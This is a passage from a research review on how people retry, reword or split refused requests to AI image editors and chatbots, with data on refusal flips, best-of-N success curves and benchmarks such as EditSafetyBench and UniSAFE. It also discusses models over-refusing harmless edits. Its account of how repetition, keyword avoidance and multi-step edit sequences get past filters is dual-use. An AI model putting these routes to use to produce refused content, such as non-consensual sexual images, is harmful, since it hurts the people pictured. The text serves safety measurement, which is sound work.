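Nearly four in five of the users who wrote something after a refusal therefore still wanted the same thing. But users sent another message in only 3,046 of the 22,242 refused conversations in the 13 combinations, or about 14%. People who revise a refused request in the same conversation are a small and unusually determined group.

In Kireyev's label for the second row, "escalation" means pressure on the model, not requests for something more extreme. The difference between 19.5% and 6.5% doesn't prove that refusals cause manipulation, because the comparison group was a general sample of answered conversations, and people who open with a manipulative message are probably more likely to be refused. The categories also don't show how often the retries reversed a refusal.

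### Users who felt misread

People may retry a refused request because they want to get around a rule or because they think the system misunderstood them, and a count of retries doesn't show which. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten mental-health professionals and six people who had used language models for mental-health support. Several of the users described refusals in which the model misunderstood them.

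One user was talking about how alcohol affected him more as he got older when the model replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He hadn't asked for advice, and the conversation no longer felt safe to him. Another user was discussing the ritual use of a prayer when the model said it couldn't break curses, which she hadn't asked it to do. Both would have liked the model to check what they meant before refusing. Similarly, the professionals said that in their own work they would ask what a person hoped to get from a worrying request before deciding how to respond.

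These users wanted to clarify their requests, but it is unclear whether they did, because Tang and colleagues collected memories and wishes rather than conversation logs. Some of the reactions they report involved no revision. The user with the prayer switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini after refusals, and others later decided that the refusal had been reasonable.

One participant preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because with a blunt refusal she at least knew that something she had said had set off the system. This is slight evidence that people use refusals to learn about the limit, which matters for users with worse intentions too. But six volunteers from the United States can't show how common any of these reactions is. Tang and colleagues excluded sexual roleplay, so the interviews don't cover sexual requests even within text chat.

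### Explanations for sexual escalation

The evidence on ordinary revision makes some explanations of sexual escalation more plausible, but it does not measure any of them directly. Someone trying to reproduce a photograph of a building and someone trying to create an image of a stranger undressed may both add detail to their requests, but we can infer little from this about what the second person wants.

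The unmet-intention explanation is that the user wanted the more sexual picture from the start and first asked for it vaguely or cautiously. Jahani and colleagues measured a harmless counterpart, in which people whose goal never changed wrote longer and more detailed prompts. Kireyev's figures also fit, since most users who continued after a refusal returned to the same request. The Grok user who received casual clothes and then asked for swimwear may have wanted swimwear from the start. But that is an inference, because nobody knows what this user had in mind, whereas Jahani and colleagues had assigned their participants' goal.

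Users may also learn from each response how far they can go. Someone who gets a mild edit may conclude that a stronger one will work, even if they didn't want one at first. Jahani and colleagues showed that people adjust to what a model is able to draw. Learning what it is allowed to draw is harder, because users can see what is wrong with a poor picture, while a safety filter may return only an error. The Grok user who asked for a smaller garment after getting swimwear may have been learning the limit, but may equally have wanted the smaller garment from the start. A linked record of requests and responses could help distinguish these explanations. Users who are learning the limit should ask for more after the system complies and for less, at least temporarily, after it refuses, whereas users with a fixed intention should stop once they have the picture they wanted.

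Users may get both the idea and the wording of a request from other people. Some copying happens even in ordinary use. Xie and colleagues found 16,950 prompts that more than one Stable Diffusion user had sent, although these were under 1% of the distinct prompts in the log. In the Grok threads, where users could copy and coach one another, the near-identical requests are measured evidence of imitation, but it is still an inference that an audience made any individual ask for something more sexual than they would have alone. People also make sexual requests without an audience, as the decoy editors on Hugging Face received many from visitors who could not see each other.

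Finally, some users may want to degrade the person in the picture. They use sexual content to cause harm, and the target's distress may encourage them to go further. The requests that followed the Brazilian musician's protest seem to fit this motive, as do the requests to ridicule men that CIR recorded. But the motive is inferred from the recorded content and timing of the requests, and similar requests could come from someone seeking sexual gratification, attention or a laugh from friends. A single user might have several of these motives at once, and the harm to the person pictured doesn't depend on which ones apply.

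Neither Kireyev nor Tang and colleagues asked people why they had made sexual images of others, so the motives of the users they did study shouldn't be attributed to people who make such images. The man who was discussing alcohol had a legitimate purpose that the model missed, and one question could have cleared it up. The model has not misunderstood a user who wants an image of a real person undressed without consent, and asking the same question would mostly give that user a chance to invent a better excuse.

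## Repeating the same request

AI models generate their answers partly at random, so a refused request may succeed when repeated unchanged. Researchers need to know how often this happens before they credit new wording with reversing a refusal.

### Why the answer can change

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

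$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model can begin its reply in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and one to an answer, and the refusal scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model begins an answer 12% of the time. At 0.7 this falls to about 5%, and at 0.3 to about 0.1%. At zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The first few tokens matter a great deal because the model writes the rest of the reply to follow from them.

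Even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same answer. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that in repeated greedy runs, only 12% to 58% of responses matched exactly, and the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge.

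The same request can produce different pictures because image generators usually start from random noise, but other parts of a system may not vary. For example, a filter that rejects a particular word will reject it every time.

### How often small text models change their decision

Larsen (2026) measured how often models change their decision on an identical request in *The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in October 2026. The study uses 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, with no text added to defeat safeguards. Larsen sent each request to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered at four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with five random seeds (numbers that determine the random draws) at each temperature. Each model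 therefore gave 20 responses per request, for a total of 70,080 responses.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counts as flipped if its 20 labels are not all the same. The share of flipped requests ranged from 18% for Gemma to 28% for Qwen 3.

Requests flipped more often at a higher temperature. When Larsen compared only the five seeds at a single temperature, an average of 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. For Llama, the share rose from 5.1% to 23.6%.

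Many of these flips are not full reversals, because a request counts as a flip even if the model refuses it 19 times and answers once with a few hedged remarks. The flip rate averaged 24.9% across the four models, but it fell to 11.4% when Larsen treated partial answers as refusals. The lower figure is the share of requests with which a model fully complied at least once but not every time, so it is more relevant to a user hoping for a reversal.

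Some flips also came from inconsistent labelling by the judge, Claude. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 flipped on 81 requests, but for at least nine of them its five responses were identical and Claude labelled them differently. Larsen had a second judge label the responses of two models. Counting only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate for those models from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this may have removed some real changes along with the errors.

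The rate also depends heavily on the subject. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the groups are rough, but a test set with fewer copyright requests would probably have produced fewer flips.

Larsen then measured how reliable a single test is. For Llama, one response of the 20 matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. When compared with the majority at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at 1.0. In the conclusion, Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, which raised agreement to about 95%. According to the revised abstract, one sample is enough for greedy decoding, but low temperatures need three, higher ones need more, and tests that mix temperatures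 need ten.

This advice works for finding out what a model usually does, but someone who keeps retrying needs the model to comply only once. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, three samples will all be refusals 86% of the time, and the majority label will almost certainly be "refuse" no matter how many samples the tester takes.

### From one attempt to many

Let $p$ be the chance that the system complies with a given request on one attempt. The chance that it refuses is $1 - p$, and if attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all $n$ of them is $(1 - p)^n$. The chance of at least one compliance is therefore

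$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a request has a $p = 0.05$ chance of succeeding each time, a user who sends it $n = 10$ times has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Independence is a reasonable assumption when each attempt starts a new conversation and the system doesn't change. It is more doubtful within one conversation, where the model's input includes its earlier refusal, or on a product that restricts accounts after repeated violations.

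It is tempting to put a benchmark's average success rate into the formula, but the result will usually be wrong. Suppose 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average is 5%, and after ten attempts each, still only 5% of the requests have succeeded. Different mixtures with the same average give very different results:

| Chance of success on each attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
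|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% for a twentieth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A test that sends each request once can't distinguish between these rows. Applying the formula to the average gives the first row, which is the highest possible result for that average because differences between requests can only lower the result.

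Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and fit a curve to the spread of these chances. Let $S_n$ be the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after $n$ attempts. For a larger number of attempts $N$, they estimate

$$1 - S_N \approx (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

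where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have almost no chance. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.2, about 75% will have succeeded after 1,000. Treating all requests as equally likely to succeed would predict practically 100%. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Their experiments used requests altered to defeat safeguards, so they support the method but don't show how unchanged requests behave.

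Temperature can change how success rates are spread across requests without changing their average. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times per request under each of 49 settings. The average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from almost no chance to a small chance per attempt, which adds up over 49 attempts.

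Larsen also estimated how many attempts a persistent user would need. The median was two among the 454 combinations of request and model with at least one full compliance, which made up only 13% of the total. A median of two implies that half of these combinations complied in about half of their attempts or more. They include requests that the model was already inclined to grant, so the figure doesn't show that a model will drop a firm refusal on the second try.

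Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested persistence more directly by sending 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none succeeded by any of their three measures. With 100 responses per request, a check for refusal phrases counted all of the requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 50%. One researcher who read the responses informally counted about 42%. Some responses without a refusal were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

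The range from 42% to 100% is partly a result of repetition, because judging errors accumulate over attempts just as successes do. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each failed response, it has a 63% chance of wrongly passing at least one out of 100. The 50% and 42% figures are therefore more believable than the 100%, though even they come from an old, small model.

### Larger models and image editors

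These experiments don't show how often a current image product reverses a refusal when a user repeats a request, because they tested small text models without the filters and account rules of a commercial service. A newer paper, *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), includes repeated runs in its evaluation of 13 models, including several versions of GPT-5.6. But the simulated user adapts its messages to the model's replies, so the requests may differ between runs.

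Some evidence suggests that recent models refuse certain requests consistently. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 kept refusing four harmless creative prompts as cyber-security violations over several attempts. According to *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generation, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests and refused some neutral prompts about nationality on all three seeds. Three refusals are weak evidence of a fixed rule, however, because a prompt that succeeds half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

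The closest evidence on editing comes from Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*. They asked two commercial models to change the apparent race and sexual orientation of people in 1,002 AI-generated portraits, with eight edits per portrait. They sent each request up to five times under identical conditions, mostly in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image almost never refused, and its responses were consistent. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. It produced no picture after five tries for 1,896 of the 8,016 requests, or 24%.

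That 24% leaves out every request that the model refused at first and granted later, but the formula helps estimate how many there could have been. If every request had the same chance of refusal and the tries were independent, a 24% chance of five straight refusals would imply a 75% chance of refusal on the first try. If no answer ever changed, the first-try refusal rate would be 24%. The true rate must lie between these two, so repetition could have reversed anywhere from very few to about two-thirds of the first refusals.

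Datta and colleagues tested no sexual edits, and OpenAI has released newer image models since. They also used the models through developer access. In March 2026, the web version of OpenAI's product refused this kind of edit, while Gemini's still complied. Their most transferable finding is that a commercial image editor can refuse a request on one attempt and fulfill the identical request on another.

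Safety research on image generators often measures how frequently they produce unsafe pictures, not whether repeating a request reverses a refusal. *InGuard* (2026) used one fixed seed for every picture, which gives one draw per prompt. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports both the share of unsafe pictures and the share of prompts that yielded at least one unsafe picture among ten. The second rate is closer to what a persistent user would experience. Some product tests also count several outputs per request. But an unsafe picture after nine harmless ones is a reversal only if the system refused first.

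Image products also make it easy to mistake a technical failure for a refusal. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of AI models attempting simulated break-ins, reported that Claude refused at random 42% of the time. The researchers later withdrew the figure because they had counted capacity failures at Anthropic's service as refusals. Similarly, if a retry succeeded because a busy server had recovered, it would look as if the model had reversed a refusal.

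### The control that a test of rewording needs

Some refused requests can be expected to succeed when resent unchanged, because the system usually grants them and happened to refuse the first time. If a researcher rewords 100 requests that a system has refused once and 20 succeed, but resending the original wording would have produced 12 successes, the new wording accounts for only about eight.

Published comparisons often lack this control. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier evaluation that gave each method of altering requests about 50 attempts but gave the unaltered requests only one. In that evaluation, 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B. When they sampled the same requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. The best method in the earlier evaluation had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used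 different judges, 2.0 is an unusually high temperature, and many of the requests did not clearly violate any policy. Even so, most of the best method's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

A fair test would send the original and reworded requests equally often, to the same version of the system with the same settings. If the reworded request follows the refusal in the same conversation, the repeated original should too, because the earlier refusal may affect both. Alternating the two would guard against a filter update halfway through the test. A handful of attempts won't be enough. If the original succeeds once in 20 tries and the new wording succeeds four times in 20, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. Kireyev used the same randomness to study how users react to refusals, but a study of rewording has to measure that randomness separately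 for each request.

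## Benchmarks of single image edits

If an image editor decides whether to refuse mostly from the instruction, a user can change the decision by rewording the instruction without changing the photograph. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true of four editing systems. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, released in November 2026, pairs 660 pictures with nine fixed instructions. They sent all 5,940 pairs to each system, for 23,760 runs in total. The systems from Google and OpenAI blocked more than 80% of instructions with a harmful aim, but fewer than 25% of neutral instructions applied to harmful pictures.

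### Nine instructions for every picture

The pictures come from UnsafeBench, an earlier collection of safe and unsafe images in 11 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. Yang and colleagues took 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures from each category, half of them made by people and half by AI. To avoid borderline cases, they ran the collection through OpenAI's moderation tool and chose the safe pictures with the lowest risk scores and the unsafe ones with the highest. This makes the contrast between safe and unsafe pictures clearer, but it leaves out the pictures that users and filters probably disagree about most often.

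Three of the nine instructions are for neutral edits: improving the quality, adjusting the brightness and contrast, and cropping the picture. Three are for protective edits, such as blurring private details. The other three have unsafe intent, meaning they are requests to amplify or spread harmful content. None is specific to one picture, so all nine can be used with all 660 pictures.

The benchmark has three measures, each of which is the share of some group of requests that a system blocked:

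- *Unsafe intent refusal* covers the 1,980 requests with an unsafe instruction, whatever the picture shows.
- *Unsafe neutral refusal* covers the 990 requests that combine an unsafe picture with a neutral instruction.
- *Safe over-refusal* covers the other 2,970 requests, which the researchers think a system should allow. These are neutral edits to safe pictures and protective edits to any picture.

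A good system should score high on the first measure and low on the third. Yang and colleagues also treat a high score on the second as good but acknowledge that this is debatable. Brightening a violent photograph may do no new harm, but improving the quality of a sexual one could help it spread.

A block is either a refusal or a persistent error. Rerunning failed requests eliminated the technical errors for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ("Gemini") and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini ("GPT"), so all their remaining blocks were refusals.

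### How much the words matter

Gemini blocked 87.1% of the edits with unsafe intent and GPT blocked 81.6%. For neutral edits to unsafe pictures, the figures were only 24.2% and 22.4%. The full results, converted here from the share allowed to the share blocked, separate the effect of the words from that of the picture:

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
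| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Protective | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Unsafe intent | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Protective | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe intent | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

When the instruction had unsafe intent, Gemini and GPT each blocked edits of safe and unsafe pictures at almost the same rate. The gaps of 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points are small enough to be chance. However, changing the instruction from unsafe to neutral on the same unsafe pictures lowered Gemini's block rate by 63 percentage points.

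That drop doesn't measure how often rewording a request reverses a refusal, because EditSafetyBench doesn't include differently worded requests for the same result. A user who wanted to make a picture more harmful and instead gets a brighter copy hasn't obtained what the system refused. The benchmark does show that the decision depends heavily on the words in the request.

Two of the unsafe instructions come closer to such a test. GPT refused one for every picture but allowed the other for 33% of pictures, although OpenAI's moderation tool gives both texts the same risk score. Each instruction was tried with all 660 pictures, so random variation can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to a keyword in the first instruction. If so, a user might get a different answer by avoiding one word. But the two instructions ask for different changes to the picture, and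 GPT may have treated one as worse for a good reason. Telling these explanations apart would require two instructions with the same meaning but different wording.

The title *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* also slightly overstates the case. With neutral instructions, Gemini and GPT blocked unsafe pictures about 14 and 16 percentage points more often than safe ones. They also had little reason to refuse some of the "unsafe" pictures, because the benchmark's definitions, from a 2022 OpenAI policy, count pictures of politicians, protests and people with health problems as potentially unsafe. A model that agrees to crop a photograph of a protest may still have recognized what it shows.

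Another test by the same researchers shows that the picture can affect whether GPT blocks an edit even when the instruction is unsafe. They sent the same nine instructions with 200 everyday photographs from MagicBrush, an image-editing dataset. GPT blocked 68.5% of the edits with unsafe intent, compared with 81.5% for the benchmark's safe pictures. Both groups of pictures were safe, so the difference probably comes from their subject matter. The benchmark's safe pictures touch on themes such as violence, which seems to have led GPT to block more edits.

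A system can check the words and the picture separately and still fail to compare them. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found a similar failure with edits that were impossible rather than forbidden, such as changing the third pond in a picture that doesn't have three. None of the models it tested declined more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. The reasoning that five models wrote before editing showed that they either didn't check the instruction against the picture or detected the conflict and quietly worked around it. This is only a parallel, since a model that fails to detect a missing pond may still recognise a forbidden edit.

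### Sexual pictures

Whether the picture was safe mattered most in the sexual category. There, GPT allowed 60.4% of all edits to safe pictures but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones, while Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%. In the hate category, by contrast, GPT allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the many years developers have spent on software that detects nudity, and say that hateful or political content depends more on context.

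These figures combine all nine instructions, but they still put an upper limit on how much rewording could have helped. Six of the instructions were neutral or protective. Even if every edit that GPT allowed on unsafe sexual pictures used one of those six, GPT still blocked at least 78% of the neutral and protective edits to such pictures. The same calculation gives at least 63% for Gemini. Each category has only 30 unsafe pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but someone who uploads a sexual picture evidently can't rely on a harmless instruction to get it edited.

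In requests to undress people, the photograph usually shows someone clothed, and only the instruction reveals what the user wants. A nudity detector won't flag the upload, so the system has to recognize the request from its wording or block the finished picture. EditSafetyBench doesn't test how well systems do either, because none of its instructions is specifically sexual and it doesn't assess the edited pictures.

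In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made photographs that trigger refusals on their own, to protect people from unwanted editing of their pictures. They altered only the photographs, in ways that viewers can't see, and commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI refused to edit them more than 88% of the time, regardless of the instruction.

The safe and unsafe pictures in EditSafetyBench are different photographs, so they may differ in more than their safety. The similarly named SafeEditBench, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), avoids this problem by pairing each unsafe image with a nearly identical safe version. But it tests classifiers that judge finished images, not systems that carry out edits. Combining SafeEditBench's matched pictures with EditSafetyBench's fixed instructions would give a cleaner estimate of how much the picture matters.

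Systems also differ in which subjects they block, and the differences don't always match their policies. Yang and colleagues read OpenAI's policy as explicitly covering political content and Google's as not addressing it. Yet GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. A user refused by one product may therefore succeed with the same request on another.

### What Qwen's hosted service adds

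Alibaba offers its Qwen image editor both as a hosted service and as a download that anyone with suitable hardware can run without the company's involvement. Yang and colleagues tested both versions, which they say share the same underlying model, to see what the service adds.

The local model carried out every request. The hosted version blocked 6.8% of requests, each time returning an error code rather than a stated refusal. The researchers counted these errors as blocks because they recurred when the requests were rerun, but nobody outside Alibaba can be sure what caused them.

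The errors look much more like those of an image filter that mostly detects nudity than those of a basic text filter, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret them. In their figures, the hosted version blocked 11% to 12% of edits to unsafe pictures, whether the instruction was neutral, protective or unsafe, but about 2% of edits to safe pictures. It blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, and these made up nearly half of its blocks on unsafe pictures.

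With a filter like that, rewording a blocked instruction would do little good. Someone who runs the model locally has no refusal to reverse. OpenAI's model sometimes refused Datta and colleagues' portrait edits, but they got no refusals from an openly available Qwen model. How far revision can change a refusal therefore depends largely on the checks the provider builds around the model.

### When the system refuses a harmless edit

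Gemini blocked 14.0% of the edits that Yang and colleagues considered benign, and GPT blocked 11.5%, so some reversals in image editing probably correct mistaken refusals.

The rates vary a good deal with the picture. Both systems blocked about 20% of protective edits to unsafe pictures, such as blurring the faces in a violent news photograph. Some of these blocks may not be over-refusals, since a provider may not want its system to process certain pictures for any purpose. For safe pictures, the rates were 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT. For the everyday photographs from MagicBrush, they fell to 3.6% and 0.7%.

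Yang and colleagues compare these last two figures with the overall rates of 14.0% and 11.5%, which exaggerates the drop because the overall rates include unsafe pictures. The like-for-like comparison is with 10.9% and 7.0%. The drop is still large, so mistaken refusals mostly affect people whose pictures involve sensitive subjects and would rarely affect someone editing a holiday photograph.

Earlier tests of over-refusal could not detect this pattern because they did not use uploaded pictures. *OVERT* (2025), for example, has 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories for testing systems that create images from text alone. When such a system refuses a harmless prompt, the user can at least look for the problem in the wording.

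When a model refuses to edit an image, there may be nothing in the wording to fix. "Adjust the brightness" is a harmless instruction, so when GPT refuses it, the likely cause is the photograph. The user can explain what the photograph is for, but EditSafetyBench includes no such explanations, so its results don't show whether they would help. If those results carry over to real use, they suggest that refusals of harmful edits to ordinary photographs depend mainly on the words, which the user can change, while mistaken refusals of harmless edits depend more on the picture, which the user usually needs to keep.

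### Declining to judge a face, agreeing to edit it

Datta and colleagues tested the same two commercial models as Yang and colleagues. Their study focuses more on stereotypes than on safety filters, and Digital Trends reports that it was accepted at EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language technology. One part compares what the models will write about a face with the edits they will make to it.

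The researchers showed both models 150 of their AI-generated portraits and asked whether each person was gay or straight. The models consistently declined, typically explaining that no one can tell from appearance. When asked which of two people in a pair of portraits was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused in 92% of cases and GPT in 91%. Yet when asked to edit portraits so that people would look gay or straight and of a particular race, Gemini almost always did so, and GPT did so within five tries for about three-quarters of the requests.

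The models changed the portraits, and their edits expressed the same stereotype that they declined to endorse in words. Datta and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed at about 85% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face, so the backgrounds weren't responsible.

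This inconsistency isn't a reversal, because a user who wanted a guess about a real person's sexuality still doesn't have it after receiving an edited portrait. The guess might put the person in danger, while the edit reveals nothing about them. The comparison does suggest that a model can refuse one form of a request and accept another form of the same idea.

GPT also refused an otherwise identical instruction more often when it contained "gay" than when it contained "straight", and more often when it named Asian or Hispanic identities than Black or White ones. The share of requests that GPT refused on all five tries ranged from 17% to 30% across three collections of portraits. In a smaller check with 100 photographs of real people, GPT refused 21% of requests and Gemini refused 2.75%, a higher rate for Gemini than with artificial faces.

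Datta and colleagues also reworded one of their own requests, and the result is the closest example in either study of new wording changing the outcome. The request was to make people look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. With the first wording, GPT refused 79.3% of requests to make a Black person look as if they had a record, compared with 17.3% of requests to make them look as if they had none. The researchers changed the wording because the pictures GPT did produce contained telltale details that would have spoiled the later analysis. Both models then complied more than 97% of the time.

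Refusals may have fallen because the new wording also changed what the picture would show. GPT may have been responding to a milder request, or its output filter may have had less to block. The researchers wanted to fix a problem with their pictures and didn't set up the two wordings as a controlled test of refusal rates. The fall is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show how often GPT would reverse a refusal when a user asks for the same picture in different words.

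### Separate requests to older models

Both studies used single requests sent through developer access. Yang and colleagues changed the instruction between independent requests, and when Datta and colleagues repeated a request, they kept it the same. Neither study tested what happens when a user revises a refused request in the same conversation, where the earlier request might make the system more likely to refuse, or the user's explanation might make it less likely to. Testing single edits also misses a problem that arises in sequences of edits, where each picture becomes the starting point for the next.

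Yang and colleagues also recorded only whether the system allowed an edit. A system that accepts an unsafe instruction may still return a harmless picture, particularly if the instruction is vague, so the rate at which GPT allowed unsafe edits (18%) doesn't measure how often it produced harmful pictures.

The tested models are also no longer the newest. OpenAI has scheduled gpt-image-1-mini to shut down on 1 December 2026 and recommends GPT-Image-2.6, released on 4 November according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Google released Nano Banana 2.1 in October and has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users since September. Datta and colleagues informally reran some of their requests as late as 31 August and saw the same pattern, but they used the same models. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) mentions checks on both prompts and images, and the accompanying safety document describes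 a monitor that considers the two together. If that monitor works well, rewording a request should matter less than it did for gpt-image-1-mini, but neither study has tested it.

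## Benchmarks of requests spread over several steps

Someone might ask an image editor to brighten the sky in a photograph of a political rally, then thin out the crowd, then change the words on a banner. Each edit is routine, so a system that checks each request separately may not refuse any of them, but the final photograph misrepresents what happened.

A filter that inspects every finished picture could catch one that is visibly forbidden, whatever steps led to it. But the altered picture of the rally looks like a picture of any other rally, so the filter would need the original to detect the change. Intimate images pose a similar problem, since the picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it is real or consented to it. Refusing earlier in the sequence would also block people who only wanted a brighter sky and fewer strangers in the background.

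Tests of single edits, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, can't show how well systems handle requests spread over several steps. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of realistic AI-generated images, recommends testing whole editing sequences because misuse can depend on how refusal filters respond to successive revisions. Lee and colleagues' UniSAFE benchmark includes such a test.

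### One harmful target, several ways to ask

UniSAFE appeared in March 2026. It has 6,802 test cases and covers 15 models, 13 of them open models that anyone can download. To compare tasks fairly, Lee and colleagues kept the harmful result the same and changed how the user asks for it. They collected small elements that make a request break policy and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, build each one into a description of a forbidden picture or text. Each picture description then became four tests:

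- In the *direct request*, the model generates the picture from the description.
- In the *single edit*, the model receives a picture and an instruction that each look harmless but together lead to the forbidden result.
- In the *composition*, the model has to combine two harmless-looking pictures.
- In the *four-turn sequence*, the model generates a harmless picture from text and then edits it three times, and the last edit completes the forbidden result.

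The total of 6,802 implies 781 picture descriptions, but the figure in an appendix is 862. The rest of the benchmark consists of three tests with text answers.

The comparison between a single edit and four turns isn't perfectly controlled, because a single edit starts from a picture the researchers supplied, while a four-turn sequence starts from one the tested model has just made. The researchers made their starting pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one of the models they tested, and discarded cases in which it refused, so the remaining cases may lean towards requests that Gemini accepts. They also avoided descriptions blatant enough for a simple filter to catch, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests succeed.

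Three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) each decided whether every output broke policy and rated its risk, with 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless output, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. The harmful-output rate is the average of their yes-or-no decisions, weighted so that each category of harm counts equally. Three people also rated a sample of the outputs, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with the AI judges' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

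That figure is less reassuring than it looks. It is based on 20 averages, one for each combination of model and task, ranging from GPT-5's text answers, which were seldom harmful, to Qwen's pictures, which often were. Judges can rank such different cases correctly and still miss a difference of two or three percentage points. The human raters also scored only GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen models, while the AI judges disagreed most about some of the others. For the open model SEED-X, the three AI judges put the harmful-output rate over four turns at 2.2%, 39.0% and 27.6%.

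Lee and colleagues recorded how harmful the outputs were and whether each refusal came from the model or the surrounding system. Every GPT-5 or Gemini refusal in picture tasks came from the surrounding system, which returned an error or an empty response. In text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals were in the model's own words, while most of Gemini's were still system blocks. The open models never refused.

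### Single edits compared with four turns

Ten models could do both editing tasks. These are their harmful-output rates, with the direct request for comparison:

| Model | Direct request | Single edit | Four turns | Four turns minus single edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% | +2.3 |
| UniLiP | 60.5% | 36.2% | 46.7% | +10.5 |
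| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% | +5.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% | −3.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 36.0% | −9.5 |
| UniPic 2.0 | 65.3% | 54.9% | 42.7% | −12.2 |
| Nexus-Gen | 42.6% | 40.2% | 19.4% | −20.8 |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 44.4% | 23.0% | −21.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% | −27.5 |

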